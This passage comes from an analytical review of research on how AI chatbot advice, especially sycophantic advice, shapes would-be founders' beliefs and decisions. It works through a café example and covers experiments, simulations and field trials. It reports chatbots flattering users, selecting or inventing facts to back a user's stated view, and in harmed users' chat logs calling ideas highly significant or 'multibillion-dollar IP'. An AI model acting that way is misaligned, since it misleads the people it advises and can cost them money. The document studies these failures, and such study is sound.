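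Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, and it may be a good field for a new company. They found clearer evidence of bias in salary estimates. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' estimates by about 10 percent, while the AI jobs in their matched pairs paid 2.7 percent more. If models similarly exaggerate the returns to AI startups, that would add a slant towards one market to any general one, but the researchers didn't test for this.

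Other research finds that AI business advice in general is similarly narrow. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes a study that asked seven models to choose between strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, in 15,000 simulations. The models usually favoured the same fashionable strategy whatever the company's circumstances. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different models proposed similar solutions, mostly digital ones.

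*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It compares students' ideas for products costing under $50 with ideas from AI. It measures diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas, so a higher number means a more varied set.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Four companies' models combined | 0.76 |
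| GPT-4o, given a range of invented personas | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, asked for many ideas at once | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea in each separate session | 0.45 |

The test in the bottom row looks most like thousands of founders separately asking a chatbot for a business idea, but every session used the same request, while real founders mention their savings, their skills and where they live. Terwiesch and colleagues found that such differences restore most of the variety, at least when the researchers invented the personas. Our founder brought her own idea, so an AI can't have drawn her towards cafés. The crowding risk is greatest for people who ask an AI what business to start.

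It isn't clear whether newer models make ideas more or less alike. In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, several later models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but one kept suggesting desk organisers. The newest model they tested dated from February 2025. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) cites evidence that different models' answers to open-ended questions are becoming more alike. Lu and colleagues concluded from their review that AI can widen each founder's range of ideas while making different founders' ideas more similar.

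Similar ideas aren't always a problem. Potential customers were more willing to buy the AI's products than the students', and an AI idea was seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. The students' most unusual ideas tended to be less popular. Similar businesses also don't always compete. Two nearly identical scheduling apps may compete for the same customers, but two bicycle cafés in different cities don't.

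### Twenty founders and five places

Suppose a new district has room for five cafés, and 20 equally able people are thinking of opening one. Each café costs $100,000. The five that survive return $250,000 each and the rest return nothing, so the entry threshold is 40 percent.

| Cafés that open | Each founder's chance of success | Result for all the founders together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $750,000 gain |
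| 10 | 50% | $250,000 gain |
| 12 | 42% | $50,000 gain |
| 20 | 25% | $750,000 loss |

All 20 founders ask the same AI, and it tells each of them that the district has no cafés and could support five. This is true and would be good advice for any one of them, but if they all act on it, they lose $750,000. The AI hasn't flattered anyone or overrated anyone's cooking, but it doesn't mention the other 19 conversations in any of its replies. It would be helping the founders make the mistake of reference-group neglect.

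Sharing an adviser can do harm even if it adds no entrants on average. Suppose any adviser has a 30 percent chance of recommending the district, and everyone who hears the recommendation opens a café. If 20 founders each have their own independent adviser, about six cafés open, and the founders gain about $550,000 on average. If they all rely on one AI that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 30 percent chance that all 20 cafés open and a 70 percent chance that none do. The average is still six cafés, but the founders lose $225,000 on average.

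Researchers have found the same problem when AI programs make the decisions themselves. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains that programs choosing independently at random overload a shared resource at a predictable rate, while programs that reason similarly from the same history make similar choices and overload it more severely. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) used a game in which players do best by avoiding the popular choice. A better model's advantage shrank as more players used it, apparently because identical models made the same moves.

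In practice, not all founders follow the advice, chatbots vary their replies, and someone planning the twelfth café in a district can see the other eleven. It would also be unusual for twenty people to ask about the same district in one month. It is more plausible that chatbots would advise hundreds of people to build the same kind of AI tool, and those people wouldn't see one another's businesses on the street.

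### A value for the slant

OptimismBench gives a rough first estimate of how much a model overstates a plan's chances when a founder asks only about success. If a model's two answers add up to 110 percent and both are equally inflated, its estimate of success is 5 points too high. The median score among the 16 models was 9.6, which implies about 5 points. A one-sided description of the plan could add up to 15 more, although some of that increase may be justified. A reasonable range for t is therefore 0 to 20 points. The middle value of 10 assumes that about a third of the increase from a one-sided description is unjustified. Zero would suit a founder who lists her plan's weaknesses and uses a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6.

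The true slant could be well outside this range, because consistent answers can still be wrong. If models assume a success rate for cafés that is far too high, t could be 30 or 40 points, and they could still rank plans well. The range also comes mostly from models that answered a single neutral question with a number, whereas a founder usually has a conversation and is more likely to hear "strong concept" than "47 percent". In the conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann analysed, an ordinary AI was more likely to agree with users than to disagree for each of the 30 decisions tested, so sycophancy could raise t further.

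The range also leaves out crowding, which makes forecasts too optimistic by lowering the true chance of success rather than raising the forecast. In the example, a founder who expected 11 rivals and faced 19 would have overestimated her chance by 17 points. The effect is probably close to zero for local businesses like the café, but for online businesses that an AI proposed, it could be larger than the slant itself, and nobody appears to have measured it.

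## How much flattering advice changes beliefs and decisions

If a chatbot overstates the café's chances by 10 points and our founder ignores it, the overstatement does no harm. The forecast therefore depends on f, the fraction of the slant that ends up in her own estimate. Experiments on how people respond to flattering AI seem to conflict. In one, an ordinary chatbot drew people away from what they already wanted to do. In others, flattering chatbots made people more confident and less willing to admit fault.

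### Thirty decisions with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest of these experiments in March 2026, with 1,510 American adults. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how much tax a household owes. Many of the decisions could affect a cash bonus.

Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards putting more into the stock fund. They were then randomly assigned to decide immediately, or to first chat for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The only difference between the chatbots was that the sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Half of the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used the older GPT-4o.

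If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those leaning towards the stock fund should invest more after a chat and those leaning towards savings should invest less, which would widen the gap between the two groups. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary.

| Measure | No chat | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
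|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Error on tasks with a right answer, compared with no chat | – | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty on tasks without a right answer, compared with no chat | – | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gap between the groups' confidence in opposite answers, compared with no chat | – | −0.07 | +0.12 |

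Although the ordinary chatbot favoured people's leanings, it brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer, about a fifth of the original gap. If one standard deviation in the investment task were $300, the groups would be $308 apart without AI and $244 apart after an ordinary chat. Extra flattery undid most of this convergence, but it didn't leave them further apart than the two groups were without a chat.

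The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, gave even weak evidence of divergence. However, in the three tasks with yes-or-no decisions, a chat that merely confused people could also produce some convergence, because anyone who switched had to switch to the other group's choice. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the convergence fell to 0.14. Opening a café is also a yes-or-no decision, so the lower figure is probably the safer guide.

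Even with a narrower gap, the number of people starting businesses could rise or fall. On average, people leaning towards the higher option moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and people leaning towards the lower option moved up by 0.10. If would-be founders responded the same way, a chat would make the eager ones more careful and the hesitant ones bolder. Entry could then rise if many people were hesitating.

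The gap between the two groups also wouldn't reveal a tilt toward optimism. If a chatbot persuaded everyone to put another $100 into the stock fund, the gap would not change.

### What changed people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann think people converged because the chats gave them useful information. Errors fell on tasks that had a right answer. Choices also converged more when the AI gave more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments. Choices did not converge more in longer chats, which counts against the idea that people just benefited from more time to think.

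One participant was leaning towards committing to many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The ordinary chatbot calculated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and said the work might become tedious. It also praised the participant's plan to turn the counting into a game. The participant settled on ten jobs. We can't know what this person would have chosen alone, but the exchange shows that a friendly chatbot can still give a warning.

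The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the AI's agreement did, and flattering language predicted them least. These are correlations, so they don't prove which part of a reply matters. But they suggest that praise like "what a lovely concept" would mislead our founder less than a sober list of seven advantages that leaves out the trade in January.

People became more confident after chatting with either the ordinary AI or the more sycophantic one. Users of the ordinary AI had some reason to, since their answers improved where improvement could be measured. Users of the more sycophantic AI had less reason, though they gained at least as much confidence. After Conlon and Schwardmann adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the reduction in these users' errors was too small to distinguish from zero.

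The more sycophantic AI also widened the gap between the two groups' confidence, in the direction of their original leanings, but not the gap between their choices. So flattery can make someone surer of a decision without changing it. That extra certainty could later make a founder slower to abandon the café if her summer market stall does badly.

### A result that experts did not expect

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic AI would affect people. Of these, 82 percent predicted that it would drive people apart, and only 10 percent predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for the forecast, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

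The result doesn't seem to depend on the chatbot being unusually frank. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less so than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has shown no clear trend since 2024.

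This comparison used only each model's first reply, so it can't show what happens when our founder argues against a discouraging answer for half an hour. Anthropic's conversation data suggest that chatbots are more likely to give in after such pushback.

### Experiments in which flattery did harm

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. After talking to a sycophantic AI about a quarrel, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

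An earlier version with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most human judges thought the narrator was wrong, and then read an AI's reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds. All ratings used a 1-to-7 scale.

| Effect of sycophantic AI, compared with non-sycophantic AI | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
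|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The smaller effects in the right-hand column are more relevant here because our founder is also discussing her own life. People may be harder to sway about a situation they know well, but the two experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the smaller effects.

The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view. A chatbot that similarly failed to mention a competing café across the road would encourage reference-group neglect, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test business advice.

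Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI about divisive political issues made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and "better than average" afterwards. That last effect looks like overplacement, the kind of overconfidence that best predicted entry in the experiments by Cain and colleagues. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on attitudes. The changes came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

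### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths studied whether AI helps people discover that they are wrong. They gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people can easily guess a narrower one, such as "increase by two". Over two further rounds, an AI showed each person new sets of numbers. After each set, the person guessed the rule and rated the chance that the guess was right from 0 to 100.

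| Numbers the AI showed | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets chosen to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses that the rule is "increase by two" learns nothing from seeing 8, 10 and 12, because those numbers fit both the guess and the real rule. Seeing 2, 8 and 14 would expose the mistake. People who used an ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident and hardly ever found the rule. In another group, the AI was instructed to praise people enthusiastically, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule, so warmth alone doesn't explain the ordinary chatbot's poor result.

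The same thing could happen with truthful business advice. If our founder asks for examples of cafés that prospered by adding a second service, the AI may find five. Those examples are little help in judging her chances unless she also learns how many similar cafés closed.

Most people who saw random sets didn't find the rule either, but their confidence dropped sharply. For someone about to sign a lease, that drop would have been the most valuable result. Its size is a little uncertain because 16 percent of this group gave no final rating, compared with 2 percent of the group that saw confirming sets. The task was also an abstract puzzle that took about five minutes, and participants had no long-held hopes for a particular answer.

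### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from the comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with AI that didn't flatter, and had no group that went without AI. In the experiment with imagined quarrels, the comparison group got AI advice that the narrator was wrong. Suppose people would have rated themselves at 5 out of 7 without advice. If the flattering AI left them at 5 and the critical one lowered them to 4, the difference would be one point, even though the flattery hadn't changed their ratings.

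Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a more sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one, and the groups were 0.18 standard deviations further apart after the more sycophantic chats. Both teams found that more flattery moves people towards what they already thought. Only Conlon and Schwardmann could test whether a typical chatbot is worse than no adviser, and for their tasks it wasn't.

The right comparison for our founder depends on what the chatbot replaces. If she would otherwise have decided alone, the group without a chat is a reasonable comparison. If she would have asked her brother-in-law, the experiments with a critical AI are more relevant, and the harm is mostly that she misses the criticism he would have given.

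The tasks also differed. A tax calculation has a right answer, and few people feel that a mistake in it reflects on their character, whereas judging a quarrel means deciding, with no agreed answer, whether the user behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved. A business plan shares features with both tasks, since the rent is a fact but the café may be part of how our founder sees herself.

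The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues measured what people felt and intended, Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, some of which had small financial consequences. People can report feeling more certain without spending more money, as users of the more sycophantic chatbot did.

### Do people want to be flattered?

In both experiments in the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the flattering AI's replies about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If founders respond the same way, they could gradually choose the most agreeable adviser, and companies would have a reason to supply one.

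Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery. On a five-point scale, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, for which a few participants actually got the chatbot they chose. These differences are tiny, but critics of AI companies would expect them to run in the opposite direction.

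The two findings are consistent if people like some flattery but not too much. Cheng and colleagues randomly gave some people a flattering AI and others an AI that withheld flattery, then compared the two groups' ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already agreed with its users and praised them, so extra flattery may have been more than people enjoy. People also want different things from different conversations. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want comfort, while someone who could earn a bonus for the right answer has a reason to value information. Participants were more willing to talk to the AI about complex tasks and those with right answers.

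Early on, a founder may enjoy hearing that her idea is good, but with her savings at stake she may prefer a chatbot that finds flaws in her budget. The experiments don't show which wish is stronger when the same person has both.

### Discounting praise

People who expect flattery can allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann built a simple model of this, which applies to our founder as follows:

new estimate = (1 − w) × her own estimate + w × (AI's estimate − the flattery she expects)

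Here w is the weight she gives to the advice. Suppose she puts her chance of success at 40 percent. The AI estimates 25 percent, but it adds 15 points of flattery and tells her 40. If w is 0.2 and she expects 15 points of flattery, she treats the advice as 25 percent and lowers her estimate to 37 percent. If she expects no flattery, the AI seems to agree with her, and she stays at 40 percent.

In the second case, the flattery prevented a correction of 3 points, although her confidence never rose. Asking founders whether a chatbot made them more optimistic would miss this harm.

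In this model, only the slant beyond what people expect affects them. That would explain why ordinary sycophancy didn't drive people apart while extra sycophancy weakened the convergence. It also fits the finding that choices converged by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as asking better questions, so this doesn't prove that they had learned to discount praise.

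Expecting flattery doesn't recover all the information that it hides. Suppose our founder's own estimate is typically off by 10 points and the AI's honest estimate by 20. The model then gives the AI a weight of

w = 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

If she is also unsure how much the AI flatters, with a typical error of another 20 points, the weight becomes

w = 10² / (10² + 20² + 20²) ≈ 0.11

The same honest view of 25 percent would now lower her estimate by less than 2 points instead of 3. She has protected herself from the praise, but she also learns less from the adviser. In the extreme case, a chatbot calls every plan a "strong concept", so she can safely ignore the phrase but still doesn't know whether her plan is any good.

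Other evidence suggests that people are not very good at this. According to Stanford, participants in the *Science* study rated the flattering and non-flattering AIs as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise how it affects them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable.

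### How a rational user can go astray

Batista and Griffiths show that someone can reason perfectly from the evidence and still reach a false conclusion if a chatbot selects examples to suit her and she thinks they are a fair sample.

Suppose 100 founders each think their idea has a 60 percent chance of being good. Sixty tell a chatbot their idea is good, and 40 say theirs is bad. The chatbot gives each founder the kind of evidence they would expect if they were right, and such evidence points to the right answer 80 percent of the time. Then 56 founders get good news and raise their estimates to 86 percent, while 44 get bad news and lower theirs to 27 percent. The average estimate is still 60 percent, but individual founders become much more certain, even though the evidence had nothing to do with the quality of their ideas.

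In Batista and Griffiths's model, flattery therefore spreads beliefs out without raising their average. But this depends on people voicing doubts as often as they feel them. If all 100 founders presented their idea as good, 80 would get good news and the average belief would rise to 74 percent. Someone who has wanted to open a café for years seems more likely to present the idea as good than to voice all her doubts.

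Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations between a user and a chatbot. The user starts with no idea which of two claims is true, such as whether the café will make money or not. In each round she voices an opinion, more often the one she thinks is more likely. The chatbot has two new facts available, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, the chatbot gives her one of these facts at random, while in a sycophantic reply it tells her whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

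A fact in favour of a claim is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds by 1.5 after each one. Starting from even odds, she becomes 99 percent certain once she has heard 12 more facts for the claim than against it. These numbers imply that, with an impartial chatbot, she becomes this certain of a false claim less than 1 percent of the time. Chandra and colleagues found that this risk rises with the share of sycophantic replies. It was measurably higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50 percent when every reply was.

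Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose the café will lose money, so each of the two facts available to the chatbot has a 60 percent chance of being discouraging. Both will be discouraging only 36 percent of the time. In the other 64 percent of cases, if the founder sounds hopeful, the chatbot can encourage her bad plan by selecting a true fact that supports it.

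Warning users also helps. Chandra and colleagues told some simulated users everything about how the chatbot works except how often it flatters, which they had to infer from its replies. These users went wrong much less often than unwarned users. But when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, they recognized the flattery. They found flattery harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it invented claims.

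This is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's model, in which informed users are right on average. Chandra and colleagues counted the minority who end up almost certain of something false, which can happen even when most users learn something. The conversations also differ in length. People in the experiment exchanged about nine messages with the AI.

The simulation makes the strong assumptions that the chatbot is the user's only source of information for all 100 rounds and that it never runs out of new facts. A real founder also gets quotes from builders and can count bicycles on the street. But she can lose money without being 99 percent certain. If she would enter at a 20 percent chance of success and her true chance is 14 percent, overestimating it by 6 percentage points is enough to make her enter.

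### Extreme cases

In March 2026 the Guardian reported on Dennis Biesma, who put €100,000 into a venture with a chatbot's encouragement. His case shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often, because reporters look for striking stories and nobody counted the people who had similar conversations and kept their money. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the chatbot, either.

The most detailed evidence on such conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chats showed signs of delusion, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5 percent the chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as highly significant. One chatbot told a user that an idea was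 the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property).

These percentages come from the messages of 19 people and don't measure the risk to an average user. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so they can't show that flattery caused the delusions. Most of the chats used GPT-4o.

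Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of this kind. Dividing that number by ChatGPT's billion users would not give a meaningful rate of harm, because most people who are harmed may never contact the organisation. Perhaps few of the recorded cases involve a business.

The missing rate could matter for the forecast. If one in 10,000 founders who ask a chatbot lost €100,000 in this way, the average loss would be €10 per founder, or €100 if the rate were one in 1,000. Both rates are invented, and we can't tell from the evidence which is closer to the truth. It makes more sense to keep such losses separate from the effects of ordinary flattery than to include them in f.

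### What this implies for starting a business

None of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether to start a business. Based on their results, a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot probably does not push most people much further towards what they already favour. This is less certain for risky choices. In the seven of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks that involved risk, people converged by only about 0.09 standard deviations, which is compatible with no effect. The difference from the other tasks could be due to chance.

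The experiments also show that additional flattery has an effect, so f isn't zero for everyone. If participants anticipated the ordinary chatbot's flattery correctly, the share of the gap that it closed equals w in Conlon and Schwardmann's model. That share was 21 percent for choices, or 16 percent with stated certainty in place of the yes-or-no choices, so w is roughly 0.2. The fraction of the slant that a founder absorbs is then

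f = w × share of the slant that she doesn't expect

A founder who expects half of the slant would absorb about a tenth of it. A reasonable range for f is 0 to 0.4, with 0.1 as the middle value. It would be 0 if she allowed for all the flattery. It would be 0.4 if she expected none of it and gave the AI twice as much weight as the participants did, perhaps because she has talked to it for weeks and has few other sources. At the middle value, the 10-point slant from the previous section would shift her belief by 1 point. Across the full ranges for the slant and f, the shift runs from 0 to 8 points.

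The largest risk of error in this step comes from extrapolating from three-minute chats to a decision that a founder may discuss for months. Repeated chats could raise f well above 0.4, or a founder with $60,000 at stake could check everything and bring f close to zero. Only a trial that followed founders until they signed a lease could settle this. The range leaves out two effects that are counted elsewhere. The useful information that made people converge is counted in S, the savings from AI advice. Lost criticism is counted separately, as c, because people in the control group had no adviser to lose.

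## What AI advice can save through cheaper research and earlier criticism

AI advice can also save founders money. The forecast subtracts these savings, S, from the losses that flattery causes, so chatbots could mislead some founders and still leave founders as a group better off. A chatbot can save our café owner money by finding her competitors and their survival rates before she spends anything, helping her build a cheap test before she signs a lease, or raising an objection her friends would have missed. An afternoon of research is worth perhaps $100, while stopping a café with a 14 percent chance of success saves $30,000 on average.

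### Research before spending

A chatbot with web access can list the cafés near our founder's street, their prices and any recent closures in a few minutes. *From Ideas to Actions* (Qu, 2026) tested whether such research improves an AI's verdict on a startup idea. Qu's system summarises the proposal, then uses public information from around the founding date to check whether the market has room for another company and whether this company has an advantage that rivals couldn't easily copy.

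Qu compared the verdicts with the later records of 396 companies, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes approving a failure more than rejecting a success. The system scored 0.63, while a language model without the checks scored 0.27. Qu had set the system's thresholds using half of the companies, which gave the system an unfair advantage on those, but it still scored 0.54 on the rest.

The true benefit is probably smaller, because the system's inputs could include text from a company's present-day website. Qu removed obvious hints about what happened later, but a polished site may itself be a sign that the company survived. The test counted a company as successful if it raised a later funding round, was sold or listed on a stock market, so we can learn little from it about whether a café would make money.

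The system is also lenient, because an idea passes overall if it passes either check or gets a warning on both. A café in a growing district would pass even if the system found nothing to stop someone from opening an identical one next door. Our founder would therefore learn more from the results of the two checks than from the overall verdict.

More research can also confuse people. The review by Lu and colleagues describes an experiment in which AI increased information overload among people evaluating startups, and another in which participants accepted more than half of an AI's wrong solutions. An invented survival rate for local cafés could do more harm than no rate, so our founder should ask where each number comes from and check the important ones.

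### A $5,000 test before a $100,000 lease

If our founder's café has a 14 percent chance of success and she spends $100,000 on it at once, she loses $30,000 on average. The earlier example of a $5,000 market stall assumed that the stall would always do well if the café was going to succeed. Real tests can be wrong in both directions. A wet July can ruin the stall of someone whose café would have succeeded, and curious neighbours can keep a stall busy for a summer even if the café would fail.

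Suppose that a founder whose café would succeed has an 80 percent chance of passing the test, and a founder whose café would fail has a 30 percent chance. The table shows the results for 100 founders who each have a 14 percent chance of success.

| | Open at once | Test first, open only after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cafés that open | 100 | 37 |
| Cafés that succeed | 14 | 11 |
| Cafés that fail | 86 | 26 |
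| Spending on stalls | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Spending on cafés | $10 million | $3.7 million |
| Returns | $7 million | $5.6 million |
| Result | $3 million loss | $1.4 million gain |

Testing prevents 60 failures but also rules out about three good cafés. The average founder ends up $14,000 ahead instead of $30,000 behind. Testing therefore saves an average of $44,000 for someone who would otherwise have signed the lease, but gains only $14,000 for someone who would otherwise have given up the idea.

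With these error rates, a founder whose true chance of success is p can expect

profit from opening at once = $500,000 × p − $100,000

profit from testing first = $350,000 × p − $35,000

The test is the best choice when p is between 10 and 43 percent. Below 10 percent, she should drop the idea without running a stall. Above 43 percent, the test costs more than it saves, because a bad result would sometimes lead her to give up on a good café.

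A less accurate test can be useless. If 60 percent of the failures also passed, a good summer would raise her chance from 14 to only 18 percent, still below the 20 percent she needs. For a pass to justify the lease, a café that would succeed has to be at least 1.5 times as likely to pass as one that would fail. Many of the tests that AI makes cheap may not meet this standard. A chatbot can build a web page for the café in an hour and count the people who click "I'd come", but clicking commits them to nothing, so a café that would fail could still get many clicks.

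A flattering reply can still undo the gain by persuading founders to ignore a bad result. Of the 63 founders who fail the test, fewer than three would have succeeded, and those who open anyway lose an average of about $78,000. If more than 29 percent of the 63 open anyway, the group's gain disappears.

Lu and colleagues cite a study of nine startups in which AI made experiments cheaper and let founders run several at once. In our founder's case, the lower price is the smaller benefit. If AI reduces the price of the stall from $5,000 to $4,000, she saves $1,000, but if it persuades her to run a stall before signing, she saves $44,000. The savings from AI therefore depend mainly on how many founders run a test because of it.

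Cheap testing may also work less well if the founder hasn't worked out what she is testing. A trial with entrepreneurs in Tanzania, described by Bocconi University, compared rapid experimentation with starting from a theory of why the business should create value. The entrepreneurs who started with a theory did better. Our founder might learn more from one stall that tests whether cyclists will wait for a repair than from five quick polls about her menu.

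### The Kenyan trial

Hands-on consulting and mentoring can help small businesses, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* points out that they are expensive and hard to offer widely. An AI adviser could save the most for people who can't get other advice. The best test of this is *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a randomized trial by Otis, Clarke and colleagues.

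Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, who sold food and clothes, farmed, or ran shops offering internet access. In 2023 they gave a random half an AI mentor on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4. The others received links to business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed both groups four times about revenue and profit.

| Owners | Effect of the AI mentor on revenue and profit | p-value after correction |
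|---|---|---|
| All | No clear effect | 0.32 |
| Weaker half before the trial | Nearly 10% lower | 0.02 |
| Stronger half before the trial | More than 15% higher | 0.09 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the mentor made no difference, adjusted here for the number of comparisons. The evidence that the mentor harmed weaker owners is therefore firmer than the evidence that it helped stronger ones, even though the estimated gain is larger. The average effect is also estimated less precisely than "no clear effect" may suggest. The main estimate in a 2024 working paper by Otis and colleagues was compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 18 percent.

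In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. After analysing more of the data, they reported in the final version that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. A typical reply offered three to five suggestions, some generic and some specific. Stronger owners tended to pick changes that suited their business. For example, one internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

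In the control group, 41 percent of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The AI mentor raised that share by 12 percentage points. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that these moves often cut margins without bringing in enough new customers.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the control group, 55 percent of stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than among weaker owners who had the AI. Either discounts aren't harmful in themselves, or the stronger owners were doing well in spite of them. The weaker owners may have discounted the wrong products, or had less profit to give away. Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation after seeing the results, so a new trial is needed to confirm it.

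The trial didn't measure flattery. The researchers instructed the AI mentor to offer "actionable, easy-to-implement strategies" but didn't ask it to judge whether a plan was sound. Among nearly 7,000 pieces of advice, "Market Research" appeared as a heading 51 times and "Start Small" only seven. The researchers warned the owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to use, but this evidently didn't protect the weaker half.

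About a fifth of the questions concerned new business opportunities, but the trial didn't report whether the advice led owners to start better ventures. It covered only about two months after the mentor became available, and half of the owners who used it sent nine messages or fewer. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might ask more about a business before giving advice. But owners would still find it hard to choose among plausible suggestions, and first-time founders may have even less experience to guide them than the Kenyan owners did.

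### Later field trials

*Mapping AI into Production* reports a recent experiment with 515 high-growth startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the control group, these startups found 44 percent more uses for AI in their own work, were 18 percent more likely to acquire paying customers, earned 1.9 times as much revenue, and wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment.

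This experiment supports the claim that AI can make starting a business cheaper, but it didn't test AI as an adviser. The startups received information about using AI, and their gains could have come from faster product development. The gains in revenue and investment were largest among the top tenth of firms. If the same is true of other founders, the average of 1.9 times would be a poor guide to what a typical founder could expect.

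Two projects come closer to AI mentoring. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a randomized trial in Kampala of whether a customised language model can stand in for a human mentor, but the registration contains no results. Educate!, an organisation that trains young people, began developing an AI coach in 2025 to support young business owners after its bootcamp. The owners log their sales and expenses every day, which could warn them early that a business is losing money. Educate! describes the tool but not its effect on closures or income.

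No completed trial appears to have given some founders AI criticism of an idea, withheld it from others, and recorded who went ahead. Estimates of how much early objections save therefore have to rely on experiments that measured the AI's replies rather than what founders did.

### Asking instead of telling

The simplest way to get a less flattering reply is to ask a question rather than make a statement. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into matching statements. One question was whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and the matching statement was that it is. They gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

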